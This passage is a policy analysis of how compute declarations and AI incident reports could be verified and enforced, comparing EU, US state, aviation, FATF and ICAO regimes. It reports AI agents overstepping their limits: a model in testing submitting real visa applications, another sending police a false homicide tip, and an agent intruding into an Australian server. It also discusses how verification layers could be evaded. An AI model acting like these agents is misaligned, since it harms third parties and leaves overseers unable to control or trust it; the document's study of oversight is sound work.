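Even a perfect account of the known data centres would not reveal a hidden one. A hidden site would need about 23,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, again in 16-bit at 50% utilisation. Their servers would draw up to roughly 29 megawatts before cooling. If the operator could wait a year, it would need only about 6,300 chips and 8 megawatts. Many ordinary industrial buildings use that much electricity, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips.

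Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there and record each chip's movements until its owner destroys it. This would work for new chips, but companies had already bought millions by the time of the recommendation, and nobody had kept a central record of them. The monthly reports that the United States began to require in November 2026 cover only some exports to a few countries.

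Chips could also help report their own location. By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long messages take to reach the company's servers. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it would not find chips that their owners wanted to hide.

Some agreements would need only this part of the system. If states agreed to cap the number of chips each may own, inspectors would have to count chips and look for hidden ones, but would not need to know what anyone used them for.

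### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The declarations of use would include model weights, training code, and training and customer data, all protected by technical measures. The researchers describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers, and argue that each could in principle support all four checks.

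| Layer | What it would do | What it depends on | Readiness, in the researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the work they did | Chips that neither the owner nor the manufacturer can secretly alter | Limited versions exist; probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Access to unencrypted traffic; for the strongest versions, redesigned hardware | Needs research and development |
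| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run samples of the work | Reliable ways to infer computation from power; a separate trusted cluster | Needs research and development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in private | Enough people knowing, and being willing to talk | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices being unable to lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents |
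| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | The capabilities of each state's agencies | In use for other agreements |

Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid some of these problems because their makers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But an accurate account might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

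The human layers are cheaper and rely on the large number of people that big projects need. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Employees could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office run by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

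The six layers are not fully independent. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and such teams may become easier to assemble as AI agents take over more engineering work. The researchers say it is unclear how effective the human layers are, and they expect that states could get around the technical layers until these are much further developed.

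### How soon could it work?

In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of measures. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Their time estimates include design and introduction. They assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, called their assumptions very optimistic, and had low confidence in most of the ratings.

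Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level measures and uses a different scale for readiness. A measure is "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if it needs only engineering work, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept.

| Measure | Rating | Rated by |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
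| Registry of how chips are used | High, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Compute accounting | Medium, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof casing added to AI chips | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
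| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Ansari |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Ansari |
| Meters built into chips | Requires R&D | Ansari |

The rating for compute accounting is hard to reconcile with the one for re-running. Accounting needs some way to verify declared work, and re-running, the method in the example above, could take up to five years to be ready. To start sooner, states would have to rely on connection limits or on inspectors reading the code. Scher and Thiergart write that states could manage with less advanced technology if they allowed more intrusive access.

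Built-in meters would remove much of the guesswork about utilisation. H100s already count their own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1% of its transistors. Estimates that Ansari cites allow 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for such chips to become widespread. If manufacturers had begun in April 2026, governments could have relied on the meters starting between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case persuading a few manufacturers to install meters would no longer be enough.

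Ansari concludes that the measures treaties need most are the least mature. He also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable if tampering would leave evidence that inspectors would find, as with the seals used in nuclear safeguards.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the developer's code, data and model weights, which it most wants to protect. One solution is to rerun the work on a small cluster that both sides control. The verifier supplies and guards the machines so that the developer cannot rig the results, while the developer guards the room so that nothing leaves except a short answer, such as whether the work matched the declaration. Guards search people on the way out, and a metal enclosure can block radio signals.

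Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips, attempts the same thing electronically. Both sides inspect a program in advance, then send it encrypted data, and the hardware is supposed to run only that program. The UK's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests on a model in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that cooperating parties can use the technology, but it did not test whether the chips could withstand an intelligence agency with physical access to them.

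Customers' data raises a separate problem, because inspectors can repeat a conversation with a chatbot only if somebody has kept it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so the main objection is privacy. They suggest storing only a random sample, deleting it within days, or letting large customers keep their own records. Inspectors could exempt small customers, but their account of the computing power used would then be less exact.

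### What nobody has shown at scale

Even honest work can be hard to repeat exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a US AI company, put the same question to a model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the software so that other customers' questions could not affect the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. This supports Baker and colleagues' view that inspectors could exactly reproduce a model's answers to customers. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some small experiments the random differences were much smaller than the signs of a false declaration.

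Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in a study covering ten types of model. The operators in that study were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who were. Nobody has published how often power monitoring alone would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

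Neither Baker and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart describe a trial in which an outside party accounted for every chip-hour at a large data centre. No two rival states have built a cluster that both trust, and network taps large enough for a frontier training run exist only as designs. Known grants for the most developed hardware proposal totalled $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes verification among the technologies that the United States should develop faster, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements.

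Any fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because a run that once filled a data centre may later fit within the computing power that checks leave unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give others time to prepare defences, since it cannot permanently prevent any particular capability from spreading.

### Why incident reports need other evidence

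Inspectors can check a compute declaration because they know the most compute the operator could have used. In the example, that limit is 120 million chip-hours, so they can subtract the use they have verified and see how much is left to verify. Incident reports cannot be checked this way, because no meter can count how many incidents occurred. A company that reports three may have had three or thirty.

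Incidents also use very little compute. An agent that spent an hour on eight chips breaking into a server would use eight chip-hours, while the example leaves 12 million chip-hours unexplained. Inspectors could verify every large job at the site and still know nothing about the intrusion.

Re-running the model can help test whether a report is correct. If the developer has kept the exact model, settings and inputs, investigators can repeat the agent's steps and see whether the model produces the actions in the log. They would also need the outside system's recorded responses, because a live website may have changed. A match would support the developer's account of that event but would not show whether there were others.

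These checks depend on preserved logs. A developer could regularly send an authority a hash of its logs, a short code calculated from their contents. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let the authority check later whether someone had altered the logs. A storage period of a few days might be enough for sampling compute use but would have been far too short to catch the Medicare intrusion.

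Someone other than the developer also has to read the logs. Fist and colleagues describe two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 that would widen the duty to report. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover some models that a company uses only internally. Companies would still write these reports themselves, but an independent investigator could compare them with the complete logs and question the engineers separately. Private meetings between staff and a verifier would be as useful for finding unreported incidents as for finding undeclared training runs.

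The affected party may have a separate record. OpenAI, for example, gave conflicting accounts of whether its agent had accessed credentials in the Medicare intrusion. Logs from the Australian server, if they were detailed enough, could show which account was right without relying on OpenAI. If a victim reports an intrusion that the developer did not, the developer's list is incomplete. A year without such reports would be much weaker evidence that the list is complete, since victims can miss intrusions, as Services Australia did.

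## What makes companies and governments report?

Nobody can work out how many incidents a company should have reported, so the authority that receives the reports depends heavily on the company's willingness to report. Governments can discourage companies from withholding reports with fines and audits, or make reporting less risky with confidentiality and protection from punishment. International bodies can rarely fine a government, so they need other ways to get states to report.

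### Fines in Europe and the US states

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules for such models. Those rules include duties to report serious incidents and to notify the Commission of training compute. A provider can face the same fine for withholding information the Commission has requested or giving misleading answers.

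California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must also report these incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if they don't. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

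To see how much these limits matter, take a company with $20 billion in revenue and an incident that would cost it $50 million in lost contracts and legal fees if it became known. If the company cared only about money, it would report when

p × (C + F) > C

where p is the chance that somebody discovers the incident anyway, C is the $50 million and F is the fine for having kept quiet.

| Law | Maximum fine for this company | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
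|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 8% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 98% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 98% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 94% |

California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of this company's revenue. Real companies also worry about their reputation and their staff, a regulator might find several violations in one incident, and courts seldom impose the maximum. Still, a Californian fine probably has little effect on whether a large developer reports an incident.

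The European fine is large enough to motivate companies to report unless the chance of discovery is tiny. That chance is usually high enough for a big training run, but it may not be for an intrusion that appears only in the developer's own logs.

Audits can raise the chance that an unreported incident is discovered. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Auditors could find incidents that a company missed or hid if they search a sample of its logs, but not if they check only that a reporting procedure exists. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of every frontier developer, argues in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

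Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and it started that month with requests for information, the mildest of its formal tools. It can go on to evaluate a model itself and demand changes or withdrawal from the market. By early December, neither the Commission nor California appeared to have fined anyone for failing to report an AI incident. The lack of fines in California is weak evidence of either compliance or lax enforcement, because a developer can have several embarrassing incidents that don't meet the state's definition.

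### The federal gap in the United States

No US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's server without taking personal data may trigger neither duty.

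The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, left that gap open. The companies promised internal monitoring, a team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors and internal teams report to that committee. The wording includes no duty to notify the government and no deadline. Each company also finds its own auditor, and there is no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In early December the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have the oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's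 *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Ten days after the signing, the government claimed that reporting was compulsory. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October.

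The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had created that week, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They named no penalty or means of enforcement. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories and told companies to honour their obligations, but if the memorandum was the accord, its published promises included no such obligation.

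Officials' later actions suggest that the duty did not yet exist. On 15 October the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting process, and the next day the agencies published their guidance on control incidents as voluntary practices. On 17 October the task force's head, Jay Clayton, presented mandatory reporting as something it was still considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

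Congress had not filled the gap either. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing a law before the November elections as "essentially shut". Democrats then won both chambers. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, whose 72-hour reporting rule had bipartisan sponsors, to widen incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed prompt reporting of any loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Her proposal could cover an intrusion like the one in Australia even if nobody was hurt.

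Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin nevertheless sees signs of majorities large enough to require incident reports to Congress and protect whistleblowers, though he says the evidence is less clear than it is for chip controls.

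Congressional committees can demand information from companies without a new law. House Democratic leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies can ignore that request for now, but from January those leaders will control committees that can issue subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. Committees generally subpoena information they already suspect exists, however, so subpoenas are better suited to following up known incidents than to finding unknown ones.

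Compute gets less attention in these proposals. The American AI Security Act comes closest to addressing it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would give the National Security Agency access to covered models and information about their training before release.

### Punishment or protection

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices. California's AI law differs considerably on these choices from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many researchers treat as the model for voluntary reporting.

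| Design choice | ASRS | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff to NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, and security if somebody is hurt |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards and near misses | Almost always actual harm |
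| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory, with fines for large developers |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential; NASA removes names | Known to the state, exempt from public records requests |
| What follows | Warnings to the industry | Possible legal action; from 2027, anonymised annual summaries |

The ASRS grew out of a missed warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and escaped. United told its own pilots, but the news did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over running it.

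A pilot who reports a violation to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim credit its success partly to this protection and partly to the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to involve the industry early.

NASA later ran a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement. An AI scheme that required laboratories to sign up first would have the same weakness as the rail system.

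Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's model will transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Trade unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but AI developers have almost none. If an AI agency were as friendly with developers as the FAA is with airlines, that might also look like regulatory capture.

Some evidence suggests that legal requirements to report are effective. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim discuss, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Device makers, which are legally required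 to report, file an estimated 90% of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's main database.

Vague reporting duties work badly. When the US road safety regulator's rules left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed or argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified. An AI law that depends on words such as "significant" would encourage companies to respond the same way.

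The two approaches can coexist because they suit different events. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and their staff can also report near misses to NASA. A similar system for AI would require developers to report a short list of serious events, punish concealment, and provide a separate protected channel for everything else. Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while other agencies usually run those meant for learning. In the United States, NIST would be a natural choice for NASA's role, since it writes standards and doesn't issue fines. Companies would find it less reassuring to report to the Super Intelligence Force, because one of its co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take them to court.

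The task force may be moving towards protecting companies that report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That page is on a software vendor's site and is weak evidence for a change of this size. Aviation's protection is narrower, since a pilot loses it if there was an accident. Forgiving a company for harm it has already done could bring in more reports but would also weaken its reason to prevent the next incident.

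Employees can report information their employer would rather not disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their study, but their evidence on anonymity applies to it. Fear of being identified is a main reason people don't report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. At an AI laboratory, where perhaps a dozen people could know about a training run, that fear may be well founded. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, because investigators can't ask the author questions.

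Making reporting simple also encourages it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity in ports, and passes each to the agencies concerned. A company whose agent has entered a foreign government's server may not know whom to tell, and a similar centre could find the right office abroad. Members of the public also need help with reporting. In a European Commission poll, people who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. A regulator that wants to hear about harm from chatbots therefore has good reason to make chatbot companies pass on complaints.

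### Volunteers in the Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary. Organisations answer 39 open questions about how they handle AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This is an easy test of whether companies will report without being required to, because they describe their precautions rather than their failures.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025. There were 24 by late November, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review for the Brookings Institution by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), and 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The framework therefore gained one report in the roughly five months between those two counts. At the time of the review, 57 countries belonged to the group of governments that support the process, but the 24 reports came from organisations in only eight. Japanese organisations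 wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two apiece, and the remaining four countries had a single report each. Eighteen of the 24 came from organisations with at least 250 employees.

The reports are also hard to compare. They run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of AI, and several marked questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues attribute these differences to the framework's flexibility, which also let a firm with fewer than ten employees take part alongside a global cloud provider.

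Nobody checks the answers that organisations give in the Hiroshima process questionnaire. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* points out that an organisation can give false information and still earn recognition under the Hiroshima brand. The process's website denies that the brand is an endorsement. The article suggests that governments could require reports by law, or as a condition of public contracts and funding. When University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring the reports, participants objected.

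The revised framework of May 2026 could do better, since more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the ministers welcomed it, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the leaders' summit texts a few weeks later did not mention the process. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, proposes adding common risk indicators and peer review. Governments have long undergone similar reviews in finance and aviation.

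### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other governments assess whether a country's laws meet its 40 recommendations and whether the laws work in practice, and the FATF publishes the result. The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of states under increased monitoring, with a public plan of what the country must fix. The "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Grey-listing carries no fine, but it puts pressure on a country because banks and investors examine business there more closely or avoid it.

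Governments respond to being listed by the FATF. It named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by October 2006 after they changed their laws. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and in February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, though some earlier research on bank lending found little effect.

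Countries have found it easier to change their laws than to enforce them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries satisfactorily met its standards on paper, up from 36% in 2012, but that many did much worse on results. Listing countries also hurt people who had not laundered money. Banks closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and charities working in poor countries because checking them cost more than the banks earned from them, and some governments used the rules as an excuse to harass campaign groups. The FATF began studying these effects in 2021.

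Powerful members have also avoided the lists. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, yet it never went on the grey list. An AI equivalent would face the same problem from the start, because the United States has the most frontier developers but no general federal duty to report incidents.

Peer reviewers could still examine what a government controls, such as whether it has an incident contact point that answers at night, or whether anyone checks the compute figures that developers submit. They should not rank countries by the number of incidents reported, because a country could then improve its score by hearing about fewer incidents. An AI list would also need somebody to act on it. Banks have a legal duty to take extra care with some listed countries. Chip sellers and cloud companies, the nearest equivalent,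 have no such duty for AI reporting.

### Aviation's audits of governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, aircraft and airports. It began regular mandatory audits in 1999. States at first shared only summaries with one another, then agreed in 2006 to make results public. When ICAO finds that a state is failing to ensure basic safety, it publishes a "significant safety concern".

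Thailand received an ICAO safety warning in June 2015. Japan and South Korea had already restricted new flights by Thai airlines after the auditors' early findings. Thailand created a new aviation regulator that October and made its airlines apply again for their operating certificates. In December 2015 the United States separately downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new American routes. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. The audit identified the weakness and foreign governments responded by restricting Thai airlines' flights, so the effects of the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate.

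Thai airlines lost routes because of failures that were mostly their regulator's, and well-run carriers lost them along with careless ones. This can be useful because it gives a well-run carrier a reason to lobby for a better regulator, but it is unfair to that carrier.

A good audit score is also limited evidence of safety. The United States scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits, but the FAA still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had not fully explained to the regulator how the flight-control software behaved. An audit of an AI authority could miss the same kind of failure, because even diligent officials may have only the information the developer chooses to disclose.

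Robert Trager and colleagues drew on the FATF and ICAO when they proposed certifying countries instead of AI companies. Under their proposal, other states would restrict trade in AI products or chips with any country that failed certification.

### Trading access for information

Tax authorities have tried both exchange and exclusion. Since the 2010s the United States has required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans, and a bank that refuses faces a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. More than 100 governments made agreements with the United States to help their banks comply. Some banks found it easier to turn American customers away than to report their accounts.

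Other governments then built a mutual version, in which each tax authority sends the others details of accounts held by their residents. The OECD estimated in 2019 that this had reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore financial centres by 20% to 25%. The United States did not join, and Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found signs that some of the money had moved there. Compute could also move to countries that have enough electricity and do not report, although a data centre takes far longer to move than a bank deposit.

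Access to American chips is a stronger incentive, since few countries can replace them. While seeking American technology, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware and said in early 2024 that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company that April. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chips followed pressure over smuggling. On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted firms. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

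All of these changes served American export controls, and none produced information for other governments. The United States has also applied the pressure unevenly. It agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. A revised bill in Congress would permanently ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely. Wiblin argues that stronger controls would improve America's position if it ever negotiated an AI treaty with China. That would be true only if the United States could relax the controls in return. A permanent ban would encourage China to build its own chips without giving it any new reason to declare its training runs.

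The EU has a different kind of leverage, because its reporting duties also bind American developers that want European customers, whatever Congress does. A developer can avoid those duties by keeping a model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama models that handled images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company with many European subscribers would lose a lot of revenue by leaving altogether, but a laboratory that keeps its strongest model for internal use would lose no sales. That matters for incident reporting because the agents behind the Medicare intrusion and the false visa applications were both models in testing.
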